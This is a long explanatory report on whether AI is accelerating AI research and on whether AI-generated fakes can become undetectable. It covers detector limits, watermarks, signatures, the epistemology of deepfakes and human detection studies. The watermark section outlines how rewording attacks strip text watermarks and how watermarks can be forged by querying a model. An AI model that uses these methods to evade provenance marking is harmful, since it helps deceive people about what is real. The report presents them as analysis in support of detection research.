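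The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

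### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

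Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra reasons that progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments stays the same, tripling software progress takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, to allow for good ideas running out sooner at the faster pace, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. A tenfold increase means that each researcher does ten days of work per calendar day, which would achieve more than employing ten times as many researchers.

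The calculation assumes that compute for experiments did not also speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If compute grows in step with labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli estimates that in this second case AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

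METR's finding about the compute used to train models does not answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerns the compute used to test ideas. But his argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, and what it actually spent is not public. The 80% figure is best treated as the judgement of people who saw the data and who called it substantially uncertain themselves.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

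OpenAI's data concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

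In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on OpenAI code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A two-part line through the results shows loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

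AI kept improving during years when loss barely changed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure, although nearly three years separate them. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but cautions that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

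If capabilities can rise while loss stays flat, a steep fall in loss need not bring an equally steep rise in capabilities. The broader indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation that METR researchers published on December 5: models differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they answer, so a model that predicts text better may not be better by the same margin at using a long chain of reasoning.

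The break may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas, which a company can do only once, and then used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use before. Mowshowitz thinks the break is unlikely to be a measurement artefact, but he reports that Toby Ord suspects one, that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that a change in how the models divide text into pieces may have affected the earlier comparisons.

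According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

How far AI can take over research depends partly on research taste, the ability to choose work that will produce useful results. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If research is limited by compute for experiments, better research taste would ease that limit.

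Models were much worse at judging research proposals. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would produce a score that high about one time in thirty. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so general progress had not carried over to this task.

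Unlike proposals, experiments produce results that a model can check, though the experts who labelled the pairs may also be wrong. AI could therefore speed up the parts of research it can test quickly, while people still decide which problems are worth working on.

### An explosion or a single step

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled once before without an explosion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster later that year. The new method had sped up progress, and developers spent the following years exploiting it. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of most of that earlier speedup.

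Whether the new doubling is another such step depends on what happens within the year, and an average over the year hides that. Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 28.5 points in the twelve months after, which is 1.9 times as fast. The following three histories all fit those totals, apart from rounding:

| Half-year ending | One jump, then the old pace | A new steady pace | A pace that keeps growing |
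|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 7.5 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| October 2026 | 21 points | 14 points | 18 points |
| April 2027 | 7.5 points | 14 points | 33 points |
| October 2027 | 7.5 points | 14 points | 59 points |

In the last column, the pace more than triples every year, as it would in an early intelligence explosion. Up to October 2026, it differs from a steady pace by only about four points in each half-year. Having only a few models, released at irregular intervals and differing in size, can easily make this difference hard to detect, but by April 2027 the gap is 19 points.

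The evidence so far counts against the first column. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the internal models in METR's graph rule out a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace, though he concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest this. Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If so, AI progress has sped up, but by less than the headline figure, and part of the gain will not recur.

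A second test would compare the pace of progress with the research labour that produces it. Cotra notes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster while the human workforce grows at its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep the pace doubled. If Anthropic's researchers went from ten times their former productivity to forty while progress stayed at twice its old rate, the returns to research would look too weak for an explosion. If the pace kept rising with productivity, the feedback loop would look strong enough for one, at least until compute ran short.

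In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously did, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought a surprisingly large increase in labour. He changed his view of the second link only slightly. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

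The AI industry's overall growth rate can rise even when no individual company's does. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Combined sales at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of sales increased. Sustained acceleration at several developers, each compared with its own past, would be better evidence of a general feedback loop than acceleration in the combined figure.

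These tests need benchmarks on which the newest models do not reach the top score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the index could flatten in 2027 because the tests had become too easy.

### Forecasts of timing

The sharpest change of forecast came five days after METR's report, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group had said that its timelines had barely moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At that point Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines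 Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put the likely arrival of such AI in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

Those dates come from several methods. Simple extrapolations of research taste, staff productivity and the share of work that Anthropic has automated put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date when those runs must also show only a small speed-up in May. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's report as the largest single influence on them. In August, even their most aggressive model had given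 less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR then reported. An error that large means the model needs fixing, but Lifland and colleagues could not yet say with confidence what had gone wrong.

A broader panel expected a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Forecasting Research Institute poll, from April and May 2026, of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. They were asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That milestone is, if anything, easier than beating top experts at virtually everything, so the panel and the earlier group are more than twenty years apart. The panel answered half a year before METR's report. A new poll would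 show how much of the gap came from missing information and how much reflects a lasting disagreement about whether progress on benchmarks turns into professional competence.

People who build AI also expect more of it than the public does. In Anthropic's August surveys, published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff have better information because they see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company that plans for rapid progress. A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than an intelligence explosion.

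### Whether the singularity has begun

Sam Altman declared in July that the singularity had begun, before any of these milestones had been reached. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts about Altman's claim. They agreed on how to test it but disagreed on whether it was true.

Altman's version is hard to refute because a smooth exponential has no point at which an observer could show that the singularity had failed to occur. Good's version is stricter, since it requires machines that design better machines, with each gain coming faster than the last. METR found that AI greatly helps human researchers but does not yet do the most important work alone. In Vinge's version, the singularity comes when forecasting models stop working. The AI Futures Project's model failed within three months, but its makers could adjust it and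 forecast again, so the singularity Vinge described has not arrived either.

Even clear evidence about the pace of AI progress would be of little use for predicting how convincing fakes will become. AECI tracks well-specified tasks, OpenAI's loss figures track the prediction of computer code, and TasteVal tests the design of experiments. None of these studies tested whether people could recognize a cloned voice or a fake video. Anthropic could double its pace again without making synthetic faces more convincing, and a video generator could become good enough to fool everyone without changing these measures.

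## Theory of whether fakes can become undetectable

Probability theory sets a limit on how well anyone can recognise a fake from its content alone. The limit depends only on how closely a generator's output matches real material, and it applies to human viewers and to software, including future detectors.

### The limit on detectors

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives the limit for text, but its proof works for any kind of content. The proof uses the total variation distance (TV).

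Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in frequency that any feature, however complicated, could show between generated videos and real ones. For example, if the speaker blinks fewer than five times a minute in 30% of generated press conference videos and 22% of real ones, the difference for that feature is 0.08, so TV is at least 0.08. TV is 0 if the generator produces every possible video exactly as often as cameras do, and 1 if no video could come from both.

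A detector gives each item a score and flags the items that score above a threshold. Having a score above the threshold is itself a feature, so the share of fakes that the detector catches can exceed the share of real items it wrongly flags by at most TV. Researchers summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Adding up the limit over all thresholds gives:

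AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. If half the items are real, the best possible detector is right 55% of the time.

The limit on detection is stricter when false accusations must be rare. If the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated content is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real items can catch at most 11% of fakes. Catching 90% of fakes at the same error rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, meaning that real and generated content hardly overlap.

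Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve. Their theorem does not prove this, or that TV is already small, but they support the assumption with two small experiments. In one, they trained neural networks on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and TV was lower for larger networks. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. There are too many possible texts to calculate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the patterns of groups. TV was again lower for larger models. But this grouping hides most of the differences between texts, so the true TV may have been much larger.

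Developers don't always train models to imitate people. They reward chatbots for helpful answers, which can make a chatbot's style less like ordinary human writing. A forger who wants a low total variation distance (TV) between fake and human text may have to train a model for that purpose, for example on the posts of the people it should resemble.

Compression also helps the forger. When a social network compresses every upload in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated files cannot rise, and it usually falls because compression removes fine detail from both.

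Even a total variation distance (TV) of 0 would mean only that the content itself holds no clue to whether it is fake. The fake warning attributed to the mayor about the tap water would still conflict with the waterworks' readings.

### More samples from the same source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the formula but argues that it is too pessimistic for many practical cases, because investigators can often examine more than one item. Its main example is a Twitter account that may be a bot.

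Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of people's posts, and the posts are otherwise alike, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. An investigator who judges from a single post is right 55% of the time. If they instead collect many independent posts from an account and call it a bot when more than half contain the phrase, they are right about 84% of the time with 100 posts, about 98% with 400, and about 99.9% with 1,000.

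Whenever TV is above zero, the TV between the two whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUC is roughly proportional to 1/TV². Halving a generator's TV therefore means investigators need four times as many samples, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 means they need a hundred times as many. Only a perfect match would make detection impossible with any number of samples, and Chakraborty and colleagues think that would be very hard to achieve because people are so diverse.

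This helps investigators expose a fake persona that has posted every day for two years. It helps much less with a single photograph of an explosion, posted from an account opened that morning. One file can hold a lot of evidence, since a photograph contains many small patches and a video many frames, but the TV for whole files already accounts for all of it. Once the detector has used everything in the file, the investigator cannot obtain another 400 photographs of the same explosion from the forger.

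The samples also have to be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to related samples and found that more samples are needed when they are more strongly related. Four hundred posts that repeat one template with small changes provide little more evidence than one post. A forger can also spread 400 posts over 400 accounts. Before pooling the posts, investigators would have to show that the accounts belong together, perhaps from when they were opened or what they shared.

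Both theorems describe an ideal detector, which compares the exact probabilities that each source would produce a given item. Nobody knows those probabilities for real photographs or essays. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a simple detector on news and encyclopedia passages, and its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages together instead of one. If the detector's scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped. The experiments used no generator newer than Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

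### Watermarks

A developer can make a generator's output easier to recognise by deliberately adding a pattern to it. In a common scheme for text, the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, a secret rule uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list in a way that looks random, and the model favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, because the lists keep changing and there is usually more than one suitable word. Software that has the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

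If half the vocabulary is green at every step, an ordinary passage of 200 tokens will have about 100 green ones. If a watermarked passage has 140, the chance of ordinary text having at least that many is about one in a hundred million. As with the bot's posts, each token is only weak evidence, but 200 tokens together can be strong evidence.

Watermarks are consistent with the limit on detectors. They raise the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated content for anyone who knows the secret rule, and as Sadasivan and colleagues note, the highest possible AUC can then be close to 1. A developer can improve a generator and keep its watermark, because the watermark doesn't depend on the flaws that ordinary detectors look for, which a better generator may no longer have.

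This approach places the mark in the choice between different ways of saying the same thing, so a second model that rewords the passage weakens the mark. The limit on detectors then applies to the reworded text, and if that text is close to human writing, no detector can do well on it. Other attacks replace words or sentences piece by piece. One by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe, preserves the quality of the text but may change its content.

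Such attacks should generally work because, if a watermark does not reduce quality, many equally good outputs must exist without it. An attacker who can make small changes, and can tell when quality drops, can keep moving from one good version to another until little of the mark remains. Developers can make this slower and more expensive with a stronger mark, but a mark strong enough to survive any rewriting would probably also spoil the output. Short or formulaic content is also hard to watermark. If a sentence has only one natural completion, the generator has no choice of words in which to hide a mark.

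Attackers can forge watermarks too. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone who sends a watermarked model enough requests can work out which tokens it favours without knowing the secret rule, then write a text by hand that detection software attributes to the model. Their main concern was that people might use offensive text to damage a developer's reputation. A forged mark on a genuine recording would do more to obscure what is real, because anyone the recording embarrasses could cite the mark as proof that it is fake.

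A forger can also avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them, so the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that something is real. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that, to prevent misuse, watermarking would have to be compulsory for all the major generators.

A company can store everything its model produces and search the store for a close match to a suspect text, instead of marking the output. This raises privacy problems, and the search can produce false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a malicious teacher who asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase goes into the store, and the student's own essay then matches it.

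### Digital signatures

A digital signature marks a file as coming from a known source, so it can help authenticate real content without having to recognise fakes. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If someone changes a single pixel, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

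To sign a fake without the private key, a forger would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The check does not depend on how realistic the video looks, so a generator with a TV of 0 would be no better at forging signatures than a bad one. To get past signatures, AI would have to become good at something other than imitation, such as stealing keys or breaking the cryptography.

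A valid signature proves that somebody with access to a particular private key signed exactly this file. Some organisation still has to vouch that the key belongs to the camera or newsroom named beside it, and the key may have been stolen. The signature also doesn't prove that the scene was real or correctly labelled. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, hire actors, or post a genuine picture of a flood in one city with the name of another.

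Cropping a photograph breaks its original signature, so a provenance record needs a new signed entry for each change. A viewer who sees only the cropped version must also trust whoever cropped it. A missing signature, like a missing watermark, proves little, because many honest people have cameras that do not sign photographs, and a witness to a crime may remove identifying data for safety. In practice, how well labels and detectors work depends on which companies adopt them and what survives an upload.

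### What a recording is worth as evidence

A person who cannot tell from the video itself whether it is real can still ask how likely it is that the event happened, given that the video exists. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes harm knowledge by reducing the information that videos carry. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability.

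In a hypothetical case, a voter sees a video of a minister taking a bribe. Before seeing it, the voter thought there was a 10% chance that the minister had taken one. If the minister took the bribe, a genuine video would turn up 90% of the time. If not, a convincing fake would turn up 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, the minister takes the bribe in 100, and 90 of those produce a genuine video. The other 900 produce 9 fakes. So 90 of the 99 videos are genuine, and the voter should now be about 91% confident that the minister took the bribe.

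If convincing fakes turn up 30% of the time when nothing happened, the 900 innocent situations produce 270 of them, and only 90 of the 360 videos are genuine. The voter's confidence should then rise from 10% to 25%. If fakes turned up 90% of the time, the video would be equally likely whether or not the event happened, so it would carry no information.

The genuine video is the same in every version of the example. *Real Fakes*, a paper on the epistemology of online misinformation, explains this with an analogy that Fallis uses. The colours of venomous coral snakes warn other animals away, but harmless king snakes have similar colours. The more king snakes there are, the less reliably the colours indicate that a snake is venomous.

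Other evidence can restore some of what the video has lost. The table continues the bribery example with some invented but plausible figures:

| What the voter learns | Fakes turn up 1% of the time | Fakes turn up 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The video alone | 91% | 25% |
| A detector at the limit for TV = 0.1 also classes the video as real | 92% | 29% |
| The video also has a trusted signature | 99.8% | 94% |
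| The video has no trusted signature | 83% | 14% |
| An independent bank record also points to the bribe | 99.7% | 91% |

The detector passes 55% of genuine videos and 45% of fakes, so its verdict is weak evidence. Half of genuine videos have a trusted signature, compared with 1% of fakes, a figure that allows for forgers who steal keys or film a screen. The bank record is thirty times as likely to exist if the minister took the bribe than if the minister did not. That record alone offsets the whole increase in fakes, but only because it is independent of the video, whereas a second video from the same forger would add no evidence.

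The signature rows also show that once cameras commonly sign genuine files, people are less likely to believe a passer-by whose old phone does not sign them.

#### How likely is a fake?

The example depends on the chance that a convincing fake would appear if the event had not happened. *Real Fakes* argues that this chance depends on how often relevant fakes tend to appear in a particular place, which is affected by people's motives for making them and other people's efforts to remove them. Better generators therefore do not determine the chance by themselves.

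A video loses more of its value as evidence when more people have a reason to fake it. A clip of a politician saying a slur is no harder to fake than one of the same politician saying a platitude, but far more people have a reason to fake the slur. A video of a friend's birthday party remains good evidence unless the friend knows people with the skill to fake it as a prank. Most early deepfakes were pornographic, and these need not cast much doubt on footage of a speech.

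The channel also matters. Suppose a broadcaster that checks its footage would show the bribery video 60% of the time if it were genuine, and would show a fake 0.5% of the time if there had been no bribe. Seeing the video there should raise the voter's confidence to 93%, even if anonymous accounts are full of fakes. *Real Fakes* compares relying on trusted channels to trick-or-treating only at the houses of people one trusts. However, people who do this miss true reports from elsewhere.

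Some philosophers doubt that the danger is large. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) draws on theories of animal signalling to argue that deepfakes may make false positives more likely and still pose only a negligible threat. This could be right if fakes are rare. In the bribery example, doubling the chance of a fake from 1% to 2% lowers the voter's confidence from 91% to 83%, which would rarely change a decision. If the chance of a fake is 30%, the argument fails unless the voter has other evidence. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that a technically polished fake is not necessarily more believable than a crude one.

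Philosophers also dispute whether 91% confidence in a true belief counts as knowledge. A person with one ticket in a huge lottery can be almost certain of losing, but many philosophers deny that this person knows before the draw that the ticket will lose. Duncan Pritchard's explanation is that knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong, which is different from having a low probability of being wrong. On that view, a viewer might fail to know something from a genuine video because a fake could so easily have taken its place. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers whether Pritchard could avoid this sceptical result by switching to probabilities, and objects that the switch would undermine the treatment of lotteries that motivated his theory. Probability is likely what matters for deciding whether to vote for the minister.

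### Recordings and honest testimony

Fallis's account concerns what a viewer can learn from a video. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) is more worried about how deepfakes affect testimony, or what people tell one another. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, and Rini argues that recordings help keep it honest.

Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks a less visible effect is more important. People who know that an event may have been recorded have a reason to describe it truthfully, even if no recording exists. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just dismissed.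 No tapes emerged, but Rini suggests that the hint made Comey more credible by reminding the public that he had good reason to expect tapes and therefore to tell the truth.

The incentive to be honest can disappear quite suddenly. Suppose an official is considering a lie about a meeting. The official would gain 1 unit from the lie and lose 5 if exposed, and there is a 40% chance that someone recorded the meeting. If a recording would convince the public 91% of the time, the lie has a 36% chance of exposure and an expected loss of 1.8, which is more than the gain. If a recording would convince the public 25% of the time, the expected loss is 0.5, and the official is better off lying. For this to happen, people only need to know that a recording might be fake, even if the official never makes a deepfake and nobody believes one.

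Rini expects the change to come through "backstop crises", public disputes over whether an important recording is genuine. Experts would argue for weeks about the movement of a lip, and opinion would divide along party lines. After a few such disputes, people might treat recordings as they treat paintings, which are only as reliable as the person who made them. In a Berlin gallery, Rini once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that did not match her memory of the place. A photograph settled the matter, which it could not have done if it were no more trustworthy than the painting.

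The bribery example treats the bank record and other evidence as fixed. But if Rini is right, a rise in fakes also makes witnesses less reliable, so the evidence that should compensate for a weaker video becomes weaker too. A second recording is strong support at present, but generators can also produce a second or third "corroborating" recording whenever someone challenges the first.

But Rini only suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became common, and offers no measurements. The argument also applies mainly to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home. And reputation, cross-examination and documents would still give people reasons to be honest. Experiments could test whether public figures gain by dismissing genuine recordings.

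### How people trusted recordings before deepfakes

Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that viewers of recordings have always had to trust other people. On this account, Rini wrongly assumes that watching a video used to be close to seeing the event and required no such trust. A thermometer is reliable because people design, maintain and use it properly, and a news photograph is reliable because photographers and editors follow certain norms and punish those who break them. Deceptive deepfakes break these norms, as do misleading edits and old footage with false captions. On this view, deepfakes make recordings less reliable, but that reliability still depends on people following norms, as it did before.

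History supports much of this. In 1871, after the fall of the Paris Commune, the photographer Eugène Appert produced pictures of atrocities by the defeated revolutionaries. He posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real people and pasted the figures into photographs of the actual streets. In the 1930s, a historian still took the pictures for real photographs of staged events. In 1869, a scandal over fake ghost photographs had already led a New York newspaper to ask, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

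American newspapers of the 1880s routinely altered their pictures, and writers invented details for their stories. By the late 1890s, journalists were building a professional identity around accuracy, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers later won trust by appealing to the same commitment to accuracy, even though cameras had not become harder to manipulate. Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who considers deepfakes a catastrophic break with the norms would have to be sceptical about many earlier photographs too.

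The bribery example fits Habgood-Coote's view that the change is one of degree, because only the chance of a fake changes. Norms work by keeping that chance low where people enforce them. But a change of degree can still be very large. The drop from 91% to 25% means that a careful voter should mostly disregard a video that would otherwise end a career. Appert needed actors, a studio and skilled retouching for each picture, which limited how many events anyone could fake. The historical precedents therefore do not show that norms can hold when a fake costs almost nothing to make.

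Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is also out of date. The paper describes most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and points to a clumsy 2022 video of the Ukrainian president, but people now score close to chance at telling much AI content from real content. The paper's argument about norms does not depend on fakes being poor, but norms take time to work. The press took from the 1880s until about the 1930s to make manipulated news pictures uncommon. Editors could also dismiss named employees, which is not possible with anonymous users online.

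Habgood-Coote makes another objection that does not depend on the quality of fakes. People may not need one privileged kind of evidence to check all the rest, because they can compare many imperfect sources with one another, as courts and historians did before anyone could record sound or film. *Technology and the End of Reality* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, makes a similar comparison with the past but is less optimistic. It suggests that technology may be returning people to the "epistemic chaos" of the ancient world, when they adopted whole worldviews based on forged documents and stories from friends of friends. Societies without recordings established many facts, but they were also easier to mislead about distant events.

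A more recent precedent is how courts handled photographs a century ago. Cheng (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review* article *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, argues that courts' worries about deepfakes are similar, and that the compromises they reached then offer a ready framework now. Cheng treats legal proof as a matter of trust. This makes the problem more manageable in court, where witnesses can be asked where a recording came from. The difficulty is that some jurors distrust certain sources from the start.

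Bayesian reasoning does not remove that difficulty. Two voters can both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the bribe happened, then watch the same genuine video. If one thinks the station that broadcast it would show a fake 1% of the time, and the other thinks 30%, they should end up 91% and 25% confident that the bribe happened. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning or fallen for a fake, and a sharper video would not bring their estimates closer together.

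## Experiments on whether people can tell AI content from real content

In theory, there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a video or a voice alone. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how well people can tell AI content from real content in practice, without tools. Groups of ordinary viewers have scored anywhere from well below chance to about 85% correct, a wider range than the common summary that nobody can tell any more suggests. Two very different results came from images made in the same year.

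### Hits, false alarms and d′

In a typical experiment, participants see a mixture of real and synthetic items and judge whether each one is real or AI-generated. Psychologists call this a forced choice, because participants have to pick one of the answers on offer. For example, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (*What you see is not what you get anymore*) showed 104 people 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were photographs and half came from five image generators. In another version, participants see a real and a synthetic item side by side and have to pick the synthetic one.

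The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it doesn't show whether people favor one answer. When half the items are real, someone who calls everything real scores 50%, and so does someone who calls everything synthetic. Researchers therefore look at the hit rate, which is the share of synthetic items that a viewer calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real items that the viewer calls synthetic.

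In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested 1,276 people on images, video and sound, and found an overall accuracy of 51%. Participants were right about 65% of the authentic items but only 39% of those with synthetic content. They had a strong tendency to answer "real" rather than answering at random. This tendency raised their accuracy on authentic items and lowered it on fakes by about the same amount.

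To separate ability from habit, psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for real items and another for synthetic ones. The viewer answers "synthetic" whenever the impression is stronger than some personal threshold. A suspicious person has a low threshold and a trusting person a high one, but d′ depends only on the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

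d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A viewer with no bias is equally accurate on real and synthetic items, so d′ is twice z(accuracy). An accuracy of 71% gives a d′ of about 1.1, and 54% gives about 0.2, at which the two curves almost coincide. Someone who can't tell the difference at all has a d′ of 0, whatever their threshold.

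A hit rate alone is a poor measure of ability, because a viewer who is suspicious of most images will also catch most fakes. A viewer who catches 71% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of photographs has a d′ of 1.8, while one who flags 71% of both has a d′ of 0, meaning they can't tell fakes from photographs.

### Images from older and newer generators

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from Epoch AI. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time, and images from models released since 2025 about 54% of the time.

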